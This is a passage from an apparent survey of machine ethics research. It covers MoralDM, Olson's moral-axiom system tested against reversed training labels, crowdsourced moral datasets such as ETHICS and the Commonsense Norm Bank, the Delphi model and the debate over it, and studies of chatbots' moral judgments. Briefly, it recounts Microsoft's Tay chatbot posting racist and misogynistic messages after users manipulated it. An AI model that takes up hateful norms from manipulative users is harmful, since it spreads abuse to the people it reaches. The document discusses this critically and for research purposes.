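The third experiment tested whether the analogy part improved with experience. The researchers built 254 libraries of solved cases, one for every possible combination of one to seven of the eight dilemmas from the first test. They then tested each library on the dilemmas it left out. The number of right answers rose steadily with the size of the library (a correlation of 0.97). The program left dilemmas unanswered less often, while the share of wrong answers rose from 18 to 25 percent, which was not statistically significant. The correlation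 doesn't measure how large the improvement was, and even with the largest libraries, analogy alone was right at most 75 percent of the time.

In all these experiments, the program's answer counted as "right" if most participants chose it. Dehghani and colleagues write that greater similarity between cases makes an analogy more likely to give "the correct moral one", but they judged correctness only by what participants chose. A utilitarian, who thinks that we should always do whatever has the best results overall, could accept MoralDM as an excellent model of human psychology and still think that leaving the convoy alone is a terrible mistake. If Ritov and Baron had recruited participants who approved of duelling, a program that approved of it might also have been scored as right.

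The group wanted to model people, so this is not a criticism of the project. Dehghani's dissertation (2009) presents MoralDM as a model of psychological findings, and the group planned to model several cultures by giving the program different protected values. The list of protected values therefore records norms that people hold, and the decision rules are a theory of what people do when they hold them.

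### Learning from similar cases

The original MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every solved one, which would take too long for a program with a lifetime of cases. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, tried merging similar cases into generalisations. They used eight dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich, in four pairs that are easy to confuse. In one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. In the first version you can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, and in the second you can throw one guest onto the bomb. Participants generally found the first action acceptable and the second unacceptable.

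Blass and Forbus explain the difference by the principle of double effect. According to this principle, one may cause harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. The guest on the patio dies as a side effect, whereas the guest on the bomb is the means of saving the others. (They acknowledge that some later findings seem to contradict this explanation, but use it as the simplest one that fits their cases.)

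A program that looks for the most similar story will match each bomb dilemma with the other and copy the wrong answer. When the program merges cases into a generalisation, it gives each fact a probability equal to the share of those cases in which the fact holds, and it ignores facts below a cutoff. If the cases involve bombs, trolleys and other threats, the bomb soon falls below the cutoff, while the fact that someone died as a side effect remains.

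Given the other seven dilemmas, the program gave the majority's answer to the eighth every time. Using generalisations worked as well as comparing a new dilemma with every stored case. With five or more solved cases, it worked better than a quick search through the individual cases.

Blass and Forbus correctly write that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. But people had picked out the facts that mattered, and the program learned which combinations of them went with which verdict. Rules written in advance determined whether each death was a means or a side effect, and every training case came with the right choice and a justification that included this fact. The program also rejected any analogy that contradicted a known fact, so it could fail to find an answer but could not give a wrong one.

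The researchers even had to supply some of the plain facts themselves by slightly editing the translated dilemmas, for example to indicate that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die.

They again took the majority's answer as correct, and they hoped that machines would one day learn moral rules from the people around them. In *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, Blass (2016) proposed a system that would learn a particular person's norms by interacting with them. In the supplement to the 2015 paper, Blass and Forbus make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, because such people could use their machines to get what they want at other people's expense. A machine that learns all its norms from its owner can't apply this exception, because it has no other norms to judge the owner by.

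### Right by luck

Taylor Olson, a later member of the same group, made this problem his main subject. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022), he argues that a system that learns its norms only from other people can be right only by luck. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it down. Tay might have posted kinder messages if its users had been kinder, but it still wouldn't have understood any more about right and wrong.

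In his dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) explains the idea with the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's character Gullible Joe, who believes whatever people tell him. Joe's friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true, but he doesn't know it, because he would have believed his friends just as readily if they had been wrong. A scientist who had tested the moon with instruments would know that it was made of cheese.

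Olson applies this to machines as follows:

1. Suppose that harming people is wrong, and that a system has learned this from its trainers.
2. The trainers could easily have taught it the opposite. They might have been trolls, or joking, or too tired to label the examples correctly.
3. The system would then have believed the opposite, having learned it in exactly the same way.
4. So its belief is true by luck, and it does not know that harming people is wrong.

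Olson's argument applies to every system that relies entirely on other people's judgments, including Delphi, a language model trained on moral opinions. He assumes that some norms are true whatever anyone believes. If readers reject this assumption, he says, he is not sure that ethics has much to offer them, let alone machine ethics.

The second step is more convincing for some systems than for others. Tay's users easily taught it hatred. But a system that learns from millions of people in many countries that murder is wrong would learn the opposite only if nearly all of them held different views. The danger Olson describes is greatest when a small group controls what a system learns, or when strangers can retrain it after its release.

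His alternative is for a system to derive norms from a few *moral axioms*, basic moral statements that later data cannot overturn. He calls this the *norm grounding problem*: given a norm, find a proof of it from an axiom and facts about the world. In the notation of his dissertation, with M for the axiom, B for the factual background and N for the norm:

`{M} ∪ B ⊢ N`

For instance, a system can derive that drunk driving is impermissible from the axiom that harming people is impermissible and the fact that drunk driving harms people. The same axiom would not yield that conclusion in a video game, where drunk driving hurts nobody. Olson says the axiom is necessary because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". He argues that a machine can check its factual beliefs with a camera but has no sense organ for checking norms.

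He then distinguishes a *normative belief*, which rests only on what other people say or do, from *normative knowledge*, which is a belief about what ought to be done that the system has correctly derived from moral first principles. "Wear a suit to the meeting" can only be a normative belief, because a preference for suits over pyjamas can't be derived from moral first principles. "Don't hit people" can be either, depending on how the system arrived at it.

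The group's later work explicitly treats normative beliefs as reports. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) define a norm as a list of four things: who holds it, the behaviour, the context and whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. One of their examples is that Leo believes cooking in the morning is impermissible. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* is about inferring what a population believes from what its members say. In the dissertation, Olson points out that such beliefs need not be consistent. A population may believe that harming people is impermissible and that war harms people, yet not believe that war is impermissible. An engine that inferred this conclusion from the other two beliefs would misreport what the population believes.

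### Reversing the labels

Olson proposed a test from developmental psychology to find out whether a system relies on luck. Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel studied how people come to distinguish morality from convention. Researchers describe a transgression and ask whether it is all right, why it is bad, and whether it would be all right if someone in authority said so. According to Turiel and others, even young children treat moral and conventional transgressions differently, judging that a teacher's permission makes it all right to eat with your fingers but not to hit your brother.

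Training data with reversed labels is the machine equivalent of a permissive teacher. A system that has only learned other people's judgments will reverse all its judgments when trained on this data, while one that can tell morality from convention should give up the conventions but keep the moral norms.

Olson and Forbus (2023) ran the experiment in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. Their system drew on NextKB, a knowledge base of nearly a million facts that builds on OpenCyc. They gave the system five axioms. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, treating people unfairly and hindering access to resources, and the fifth is a duty to help others. When NextKB lacked a concept an axiom needed, they added it by hand.

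The paper shows how the system reaches a verdict on kicking a dog:

1. Harming an agent is impermissible. (axiom)
2. A dog is an agent. (fact)
3. Kicking an agent is a way of harming an agent. (fact)
4. If an act is impermissible, so is every more specific version of it. (rule of deontic logic)
5. Therefore, kicking a dog is impermissible.

Lines 2 and 3 of this moral argument are descriptive, common-sense claims of the kind that Cyc's builders spent decades entering, and the axiom has no consequences for dogs without them. The claims therefore have moral consequences that whoever entered them may not have had in mind. If the knowledge base did not classify dogs as agents, for example, the axiom would not count against kicking one.

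The system also learns from what people tell it. It treats each statement as evidence and adopts a norm as a belief once its confidence is high enough. But if it can derive a verdict from the axioms, it uses that verdict no matter how many people disagree.

Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of transgressions from earlier studies with human participants and reversed every label. In this "Inverted World", hitting people and eating with your fingers are both obligatory. They trained two versions of the system on it, one with the axioms and one without, and then asked about the 109 distinct cases:

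| | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norms kept despite the training | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Of these, norms that rest on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Of these, norms that rest on the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Reversed conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The version without axioms was bound to fail the moral cases, because the Inverted World was its only source of norms. The other version kept every moral norm it could derive, because derived verdicts always take precedence. The experiment therefore in effect measured whether the system could connect particular acts to the right axioms. For the prohibitions, it nearly always could. In two cases it picked an unexpected axiom. For example, it classified coercing someone with a gun as harm instead of an attack on their freedom, which is not a serious mistake. It made one error on the conventions,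 because it linked talking back to a teacher with harm.

The failures with the duty to help have a logical cause. A prohibition extends to more specific acts, so a ban on harming covers kicking, but an obligation extends to more general ones. If you ought to give blood, you ought to help people, but a duty to help people doesn't imply a duty to give blood in particular. So when everyone in the Inverted World taught that you should not help an injured person, the system had no grounds for rejecting this. Olson and Forbus suggest using more specific duties, such as donating once a year, though someone would have to decide how often is enough.

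The labels call for some caution because earlier studies sometimes disagreed about whether a transgression was moral or conventional. Where they disagreed, Olson and Forbus changed the labels to fit their axioms, so in those cases they tested the axioms against labels the axioms had helped determine. They do not report how many labels they changed.

### Whose axioms

The Northwestern systems treat moral values in quite different ways. MoralDM's protected values describe a culture, and a researcher can swap them for another culture's. Olson and Forbus intend their axioms to hold for everyone. They write that some acts are "wrong, full stop", including a suicide bombing that a whole group regards as a duty. So the axioms are normative claims, and the researchers entered them as such. People added the moral judgment to NextKB's facts about kicking and dogs, as Pigden's theorem would lead one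 to expect.

Olson himself raises the objection that the axioms also came from somebody, so the system may merely rank its programmers' opinions above everyone else's. He compares this to the view that an act is right because God commands it, with the programmer in the role of God. If a belief learned from Twitter users is true only by luck, the same may apply to a belief learned from two researchers in Illinois.

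In 2022 he replied that axioms should be extremely abstract, so that they depend less on any one society's outlook. In the dissertation he adds that they should be few, and that the people who write them should work behind John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, choosing principles as if they did not know what position in society they would occupy. He thinks such people would be fairly reliable, so their axioms would be true in most situations similar to ours. He admits that he may have deflected the objection without refuting it.

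That seems right. A short list is easier to inspect than a million training examples, and anyone who disagrees with an axiom can say which one and why, which is an advantage over Tay. But the system has no way to tell a good axiom from a bad one. In the dissertation, Olson defines a moral axiom as a *true* norm, whereas the program labels a verdict as something it "knows" whenever the verdict follows from its stored axioms. If someone entered the axiom that helping outsiders is impermissible, the program would "know" that too, and decent people would find it as hard to correct the program as trolls now find it to corrupt it.

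An abstract axiom can also be false. A surgeon harms a patient by cutting her open, so even the ban on harm is too simple as it stands. Olson and Forbus reply that a contradiction between the duty to cure and the ban on harm is useful because it reveals a dilemma. Olson later suggests that the system might produce reasons for and against an act and leave the final judgment to a person.

Reasonable people could also start from different axioms. In 2022 Olson mentioned several possible sources, including Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the principles behind the moral beliefs of different cultures. These principles include care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. None of the five axioms in the experiment concerns the last three. With an axiom about respect for authority, talking back to a teacher would probably have been a moral transgression, and the system's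 answer about it, its only error on the conventions, would have been correct.

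## Surveys of moral opinion: collections of judgments and the models trained on them

Olson and Forbus's five axioms do not cover running a blender at five in the morning. Nobody could write an axiom for every such act, but it is easy to ask people what they think of a particular act. Since about 2020, several research groups have paid crowd workers to judge everyday acts and collected hundreds of thousands of answers.

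Unlike the published samples from Cyc, these collections are full of words such as "wrong", "rude" and "should". It is harder to tell whether an entry states that an act is wrong or only records that some people called it wrong. The same is true of the output of a model trained on the entries.

### Why researchers collected norms separately

Earlier common-sense tests for language models covered ordinary facts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* that such tests assess knowledge of what is, not of what should be. Citing Hume, they added that it was not obvious that a model trained to predict text would learn much about what should be.

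They still wanted a test that needed both. Taking a penny from the street is usually fine, while taking cash from a wallet lying there is not, so a model has to know something about wallets as well as about stealing. Their dataset, ETHICS, contains more than 130,000 examples. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them, after passing a qualification test. The prompts differed between its five parts:

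- **Justice.** Workers described how someone usually treats another person, then gave good and bad reasons for treating that person differently. They also wrote claims about what people deserve.
- **Virtue.** Workers chose two character traits and wrote a short scene to illustrate each.
- **Duty.** Workers wrote requests with good and bad excuses for refusing, and roles with real and spurious responsibilities. "The dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a good excuse for not walking it now, and "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is a bad one.
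- **Well-being.** Workers wrote pairs of events and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would find them.
- **Everyday morality.** Workers wrote one scene in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which he or she does not. Hendrycks and colleagues added longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

Other workers then labelled the examples again, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. They kept a Reddit story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95 percent of the voters agreed. They also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. ETHICS is therefore mostly a record of what people in three countries agree on.

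They did keep about a thousand contested stories apart to test whether models could recognise controversy. A model should be less certain about a contested story than about a clear one. When given a pair with one contested story and one clear one, the best model was less certain about the contested story 69 percent of the time. The other two models did so 58 and 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

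### Rules of thumb, and 1.7 million examples

Social Chemistry 101, also from 2020, has a looser design, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021). Its 104,000 situations come from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the advice column *Dear Abby*. Crowd workers wrote rules of thumb for the situations, each joining a judgment ("it's rude") to an action ("running the blender at 5am"). They also tagged the rules for attributes such as legality and cultural pressure. There are 292,000 rules, almost three per situation, so the dataset can include conflicting rules for the same situation.

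Jiang and colleagues combined Social Chemistry with the short everyday scenes from ETHICS and three other collections to make the Commonsense Norm Bank. Its 1.7 million examples do not each represent a separate human judgment. About 87 percent come from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules, which software expanded by turning actions into questions, adding details of the situation and varying the grammar. The software also reversed rules, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the right answer.

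Some labels came from a writing task rather than from workers' moral judgments. For *Moral Stories*, one of the sources, workers received a norm and wrote one action that follows it and one that breaks it. Jiang and colleagues labelled the first action good and the second bad, so the labels do not show whether the workers agreed with the norm.

NormBank, a separate 2023 collection despite its similar name, attaches each of its 155,000 norms to a setting, to people's roles and attributes, and to conditions such as the country. A hypothetical entry might record that people do not expect a nineteen-year-old customer in an American restaurant to order wine. This design can treat some disagreements as differences between situations. For example, another entry could record that ordering wine at nineteen is acceptable in France.

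### What an entry claims

Here is one entry from each of the three earlier collections:

| Collection | Act or statement | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | "I broke into a building" | wrong |
| Social Chemistry 101 | running the blender at 5 a.m. | "it's rude" |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | "We should not pay women and men equally" | "No, we should" |

Taken literally, all three are normative claims. None is attributed to anyone, and "No, we should" is plainly a recommendation.

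The makers mean them as reports. In ETHICS, a scene is wrong "according to commonsense moral judgments". In the part on justice, a reason counts as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine a reasonable person giving it, which is a prediction about people. Jiang and colleagues write that the Norm Bank represents the crowd workers' values and that they do not endorse particular judgments. In the notation used for Cyc's contexts, the file contains the first of these lines and its makers intend the second:

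`Rude(BlenderAtFive)`
`ist(CrowdWorkers, Rude(BlenderAtFive))`

The context is only in the documentation, so anyone who downloads the file without reading the paper gets a list of moral verdicts. The NormBank entry about wine is more clearly a report, because it specifies the place and the people and uses the word "expect".

The workers themselves, though, were making moral judgments rather than reporting them. Someone who types that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning is criticising people who do it. Similarly, each voter in an election backs a candidate, while the official who counts the ballots only reports the result, whatever she thinks of the winner.

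ETHICS therefore measures whether a model has learned what many people think should be done, which is a fact about people. This amounts to knowledge of what should be done only if those people are right. They are probably right about breaking into buildings, but their agreement does not show that they are.

The part on well-being makes the predictive character of such models easy to see. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to give each event s a number U(s). The training in effect assumes that

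`P(people rank s₁ above s₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(s₁) − U(s₂)))`

If two events have equal values, people are predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. One model gave "I won $100,000" a value of 15.2 and "I won $101,101" a value of 11.5. By the formula, that gap means a probability of about 98 percent that people would rather win the smaller prize. The model also gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher value than a severe car accident.

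The same model gave −4.6 to diverting a train so that it kills one person instead of three, and −7.9 to letting it kill the three. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this agrees with utilitarianism. But the scores don't give anyone a reason to divert a train, because they estimate how people would rank two sentences by pleasantness, and they come from a model that is wrong about prizes.

### Training Delphi

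Delphi is the best-known model trained on such a collection. Jiang and colleagues made it by training an earlier model, UNICORN, on the Norm Bank. UNICORN is a version of T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, that some of the same researchers had helped to train further on tests of common sense. Given a description of an act, Delphi labels it good, discretionary (up to the person) or bad, and adds a short phrase. Killing a bear is "wrong", killing a bear to save a child is "okay", and killing a bear to please a child is "wrong". Delphi can also agree or disagree with a moral statement.

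The table gives percentages on examples Delphi had not seen in training. GPT-3 was OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

| | Delphi | GPT-3, shown 30 examples | GPT-3, shown none | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5 | 68.9 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
| Agree or disagree with a statement | 98.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 50.0 |
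| Raters accept the phrase about an act | 91.2 | 83.9 | | |
| Raters accept the phrase about a statement | 94.3 | 81.6 | | |

Jiang and colleagues' headline figure for Delphi, 92.8 percent, is the average of the last two rows. Their figure for GPT-3 without examples, 60.2 percent, matches the average of the second and third rows, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Delphi had also trained on about 1.4 million examples in the format of the test. GPT-3 reached 82.8 percent with only 30 examples, so part of its original deficit may have come from having no examples of the sort of answer the researchers wanted.

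Training on common-sense knowledge seems to have made people's moral judgments easier for models to learn, at least in some areas, but it helped much less than training on the judgments themselves. Training directly from T5, without UNICORN's extra common-sense knowledge, lowered accuracy on "bad or not bad" only from 93.5 to 93.3 percent. The extra knowledge mattered more when there was much less moral training. After 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, UNICORN scored 24.7 percent on duty and 20.1 on virtue, while T5 scored 16.9 and 1.6. (Duty and virtue give credit only for getting a whole group of related examples right.) On well-being, however, T5 did slightly better. Delphi, which had already learned from the Norm Bank, beat both on every part, with 49.6 percent on duty.

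Delphi also needed surprisingly few training examples. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that a thousandth of the training data, about 1,400 examples, was enough for 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent with all of it. T5 had presumably already learned a good deal about moral opinion from ordinary text, in which people often praise and blame each other.

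For the journal version, Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without giving them examples, and the models scored 79.4 and 79.5 percent. Both models are now several generations old, so the gap is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

### Where Delphi fails

Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 variations on simple acts to test how Delphi handles context. For example, ignoring a friend's phone call is rude, but reasonable after a fight. Delphi gave the expected answer for 88.7 percent of the variations, and GPT-3 for at most 75.4 percent.

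Other changes of wording misled Delphi. It accepted practising the drums at noon and at 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but said it was "okay" to torture one "if others don't see it". It also called performing genocide "wrong" but judged it "okay" when the phrase "if it creates jobs" was added. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pleasant phrases such as "creates jobs", which usually accompany good actions, can reverse the verdict. An inference engine with a rule against genocide would not make this mistake unless someone had added such an exception to the rule.

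Delphi's accuracy on other cultures is patchy. It labeled kissing on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France, "rude" in Vietnam and "okay" in Qatar. Jiang and colleagues count the Qatar label as a mistake. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

A test of Delphi for bias combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving about 8,000 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Every disagreement counted as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the sentences overall and with 6.1 percent of those about social and economic status, such as being poor or homeless. It disagreed with none of those about gender or sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" lowered the overall rate to 0.2 percent.

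The fall is interesting because "people from North Korea have the right to" can be either a moral claim or a report of North Korean law. As a report, it is often false. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the first wording may have led Delphi to describe the world as it is, so some of the answers counted as bias may have been accurate descriptions. But Delphi still rejected some rights for homeless people and North Koreans when the sentence contained "should", which makes it a moral claim.

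They then trained an improved version, Delphi+, with 78,000 questions the public had asked Delphi online, many of them about race, gender and other social identities. At least three workers judged each question, and the researchers kept conflicting answers in the training data instead of settling them by a vote. The error rate on the rights test fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. Crowd workers still gave the new verdicts, but the researchers chose which gaps to fill because they thought the old answers unjust.

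### The dispute over what Delphi's answers are

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, responded to the first version of the Delphi paper. Its authors had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues argued that it was a model of normative ethics, and an inconsistent one:

1. A moral judgment is a prescription about how an act or a state of the world ought to be.
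2. Delphi outputs a moral judgment on any situation that a user describes.
3. So Delphi issues prescriptions, whatever its makers intend.

They also found signs that Delphi's makers had gone beyond describing people's opinions. Three of the Delphi authors had marked the sample outputs they considered approximately correct, including that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant. Doctors disagree about this. More importantly, the researchers' own views on coffee have no bearing on whether the output describes crowd workers' opinions.

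Some of the data did not concern morality. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice. Its answer that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee reflects a religious rule. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what someone wants, their goals or the rules, and it is often unclear from the text alone which is meant.

Talat and colleagues' other main objection was that treating the average moral opinion as correct is a category error, because morality is not an empirical question like the weight of an ox. In a guessing contest that the statistician Francis Galton reported on in 1907, the average guess of an ox's weight came very close to the truth, but anybody could check that weight on a scale. Majorities have accepted slavery, and in parts of Europe many people still approve of discrimination against Roma. Societies change such views through argument,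 in which people can demand reasons and object to them. A model that turns existing opinions into verdicts gives people no chance to do this, and Talat and colleagues compare it to "populism without democracy".

The objection to averaging moral opinions holds even if there are moral facts. Someone who believes in such facts will not accept that averaging is a category error, because people's opinions could be evidence about them, much as guesses are evidence about an ox's weight. But averaging guesses works because the high and low ones cancel out, and shared prejudices don't. If most of a crowd despises the Roma, asking ten times as many people only increases confidence in the wrong answer.

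Another question is who is responsible for a verdict. One can ask a crowd worker to defend the judgments she wrote, but she has no control over the new verdicts a model produces from them, and may never hear of them. Talat and colleagues would rather have engineers make machines safe directly, without teaching them ethics, as they did by adding seat belts to cars.

In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that they meant Delphi to provide descriptive claims, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", rather than prescriptive ones, such as "abandoning babies is bad". One can report common moral beliefs without endorsing or spreading them. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981, and the social scientists who run it would insist that they are not recommending the answers.

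Delphi's developers granted that they had evaluated it against prescriptive standards, majority votes and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and said that no dataset can represent every viewpoint at once. They also agreed that a crowd whose judgments are averaged may share prejudices. Their method came from a procedure John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. They eventually want machines to move back and forth between cases and principles, as Rawls later recommended and as MedEthEx's developers did. They started with the crowd partly because people disagree about the principles, and they did not think scientists should impose their own.

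### One answer rewritten

Delphi's answer about killing a bear to please a child, "it's wrong", could be reworded as "most annotators would say it is wrong" without changing the model or its prediction.

The new sentence is a report that a survey could confirm or refute, and a hunter who sees nothing wrong with killing the bear could accept it. A system that always answered this way would not output moral judgments, so the second step of Talat and colleagues' argument would fail. They therefore go too far when they imply that predicting moral opinions is itself normative.

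Delphi's actual answer, however, was "it's wrong", with no "people think" in front. By its makers' definitions, this has the form of a prescriptive claim, like the one about abandoning babies. The public website did warn against using the outputs as advice. But a reader of the World Values Survey sees what share of people in each country gave each answer, and can hardly mistake this for a moral ruling. The comparison with the survey is therefore a good defence of the rewritten answer but a weaker one of the original.

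Rewriting also exposes what the short answer leaves out, such as how large the majority is. Suppose that 60 percent of workers would call some act wrong. If the researchers ask three of them at random and go by the majority, the chance of the verdict "wrong" is

`0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648`

About a third of the time, a majority of three raters would record the opposite verdict, and neither verdict would show that people were divided. Jiang and colleagues used such majorities when raters checked Delphi's phrases.

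Some of Delphi's failures look different when its answers are read as claims about what most annotators would say. "Most annotators would say that genocide is okay if it creates jobs" is false, so Delphi fails there even as a description. "Most annotators would say that eating with the left hand in India is normal" may well be true of American annotators who know little about India. That answer is a mistake only if Delphi is meant to report what Indians would say, which would require a survey of Indians.

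The human rights test is harder to reconcile with a purely descriptive project. It compared Delphi's answers with the Declaration, not with the annotators' views, so it could not distinguish errors about those views from accurate reports of prejudice. Suppose Delphi's answer means that most annotators would deny homeless people some right. If most of them would, the answer is accurate and a purely descriptive project has nothing to repair. Training Delphi+ to do better on the test made sense only because the researchers wanted fair verdicts as well as accurate reports of the annotators' views.

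In some applications the wording makes no difference. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer a program that writes short stories. The program proposed five possible next sentences, and Delphi scored the story with each of them:

`score = P(good) − P(bad)`

The program then kept the sentence with the highest score, or chose at random among several with very high scores. Human raters found that the resulting stories showed more care and fairness than stories written without Delphi. The program would choose the same sentences if P(bad) were renamed "the probability that annotators would call it bad". Because the program selects sentences by the annotators' predicted opinion, Talat and colleagues' worry about shared prejudice applies in full. If annotators look down on some group, the program may leave members of that group out of the stories.

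Even the rewritten answer might influence people. Jiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more likely to say one should avoid an act if they believe most others try to avoid it. Any opinion poll carries this risk, which is a reason to publish the figures carefully but does not make the poll a moral judgment.

### What changed by 2025

The journal version is somewhat closer to the rewritten answer. The earlier paper states that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 percent of the time, whereas in the journal version Jiang and colleagues write that its predictions match the crowd workers' labels at that rate. The abstract now describes Delphi as predicting the judgments of participants in the United States, and the introduction adds that the workers were mainly educated and white. Jiang and colleagues thus largely concede a complaint by Talat and colleagues, who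 had found little evidence for the first version's claims of diversity.

Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid system that no longer relies on the crowd alone. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works roughly as follows:

1. GPT-3 produces paraphrases, and the system splits the sentence into parts such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. COMET, a model of common-sense knowledge, adds likely circumstances, for instance that the person needed a gun and that others would see them as brave.
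3. Delphi judges the sentence, its paraphrases and its parts.
4. Ten moral rules, such as a rule against killing, supply further judgments. They come from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of the morality that people have in common.
5. The system links judgments that ought to agree or conflict, then looks for the verdict that satisfies as many of these constraints as possible.

The final verdict in this example is that the act is morally neutral. The common-sense model supplies the circumstances, as Cyc's contents did for MoralDM, while the moral judgments come from the crowd and from Gert's rules. The researchers included the rules to prevent answers such as the one about genocide and jobs, but this meant selecting normative claims themselves, which they had hoped to avoid by asking the crowd.

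### Choosing the annotators

A collection of opinions depends on who gives them. Suppose that 70 percent of people in country A and 30 percent of people in country B think it wrong to move an elderly parent into a care home. If nine in ten annotators come from A, 66 percent of all annotators (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30) will judge it wrong. If only three in ten come from A, 42 percent will, and the majority verdict changes even though opinion in each country is the same.

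In a small check, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the everyday-morality labels in ETHICS, which came from annotators in three English-speaking countries, with answers from annotators in India. The two matched 93.9 percent of the time. The paper calls this figure the Indian annotators' accuracy, which treats the original labels as correct. If the Indian answers were treated as correct instead, 6.1 percent of the labels would be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that cultures differ to some extent about the right answers, although misreadings and careless clicks may explain part of it. Disagreement between cultures on moral questions in general is probably greater, because they had already removed the examples that divided their own annotators.

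Newer collections are designed to record such differences. UniMoral, which Kumar and Jurgens published in 2025, contains moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. It stores the annotators' moral and cultural profiles along with their choices, so researchers can report how annotators from a particular background chose instead of giving a single verdict.

This makes the reports more accurate but doesn't decide between them. If most Hindi-speaking annotators object to the care home and most English-speaking ones do not, a model could predict both groups' answers perfectly. A daughter who asked it what to do about her father would learn what each group thinks. If she wanted one answer, somebody would have to decide whose opinions to count. Rawls's 1951 proposal relied on competent judges, who had to be reasonable, well informed and sympathetic to other people's interests.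 Choosing annotators by that standard would require some moral judgment before the survey began.

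## Tests of language models: moral judgment, reasons and action

Someone who wants advice about moving her father into a care home is now more likely to ask a chatbot than a model like Delphi. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. These models supply much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted Cyc to hold. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that until recently researchers widely believed a machine would need a moral theory written in a symbolic language, or some way of learning values from people's choices, to reason morally. Training on internet text, followed by human feedback, turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning.

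A language model has no list of assertions to search for "killing is worse than lying", so researchers mostly ask it questions. They have compared its verdicts with people's, graded its reasons, and checked whether its stated values match its choices. Newer models have replaced most of those studied, so the scores matter less here than what each test can measure.

### Agreement with people's verdicts

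The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments that Danica Dillion and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, slightly higher than those by other people. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, given either by GPT-4o, a later model, or by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

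The experiment measured which advice people liked, so the journal article's title, which claims only that the model rivals an expert in *perceived* moral expertise, is more accurate than The Decoder's headline. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. In an earlier experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes a similar criticism of that experiment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that such results should be treated skeptically because the column's questions are so difficult.

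A model can also seem to predict people's moral judgments better than it does. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on research by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts more favourably than people did, and bad acts more harshly.

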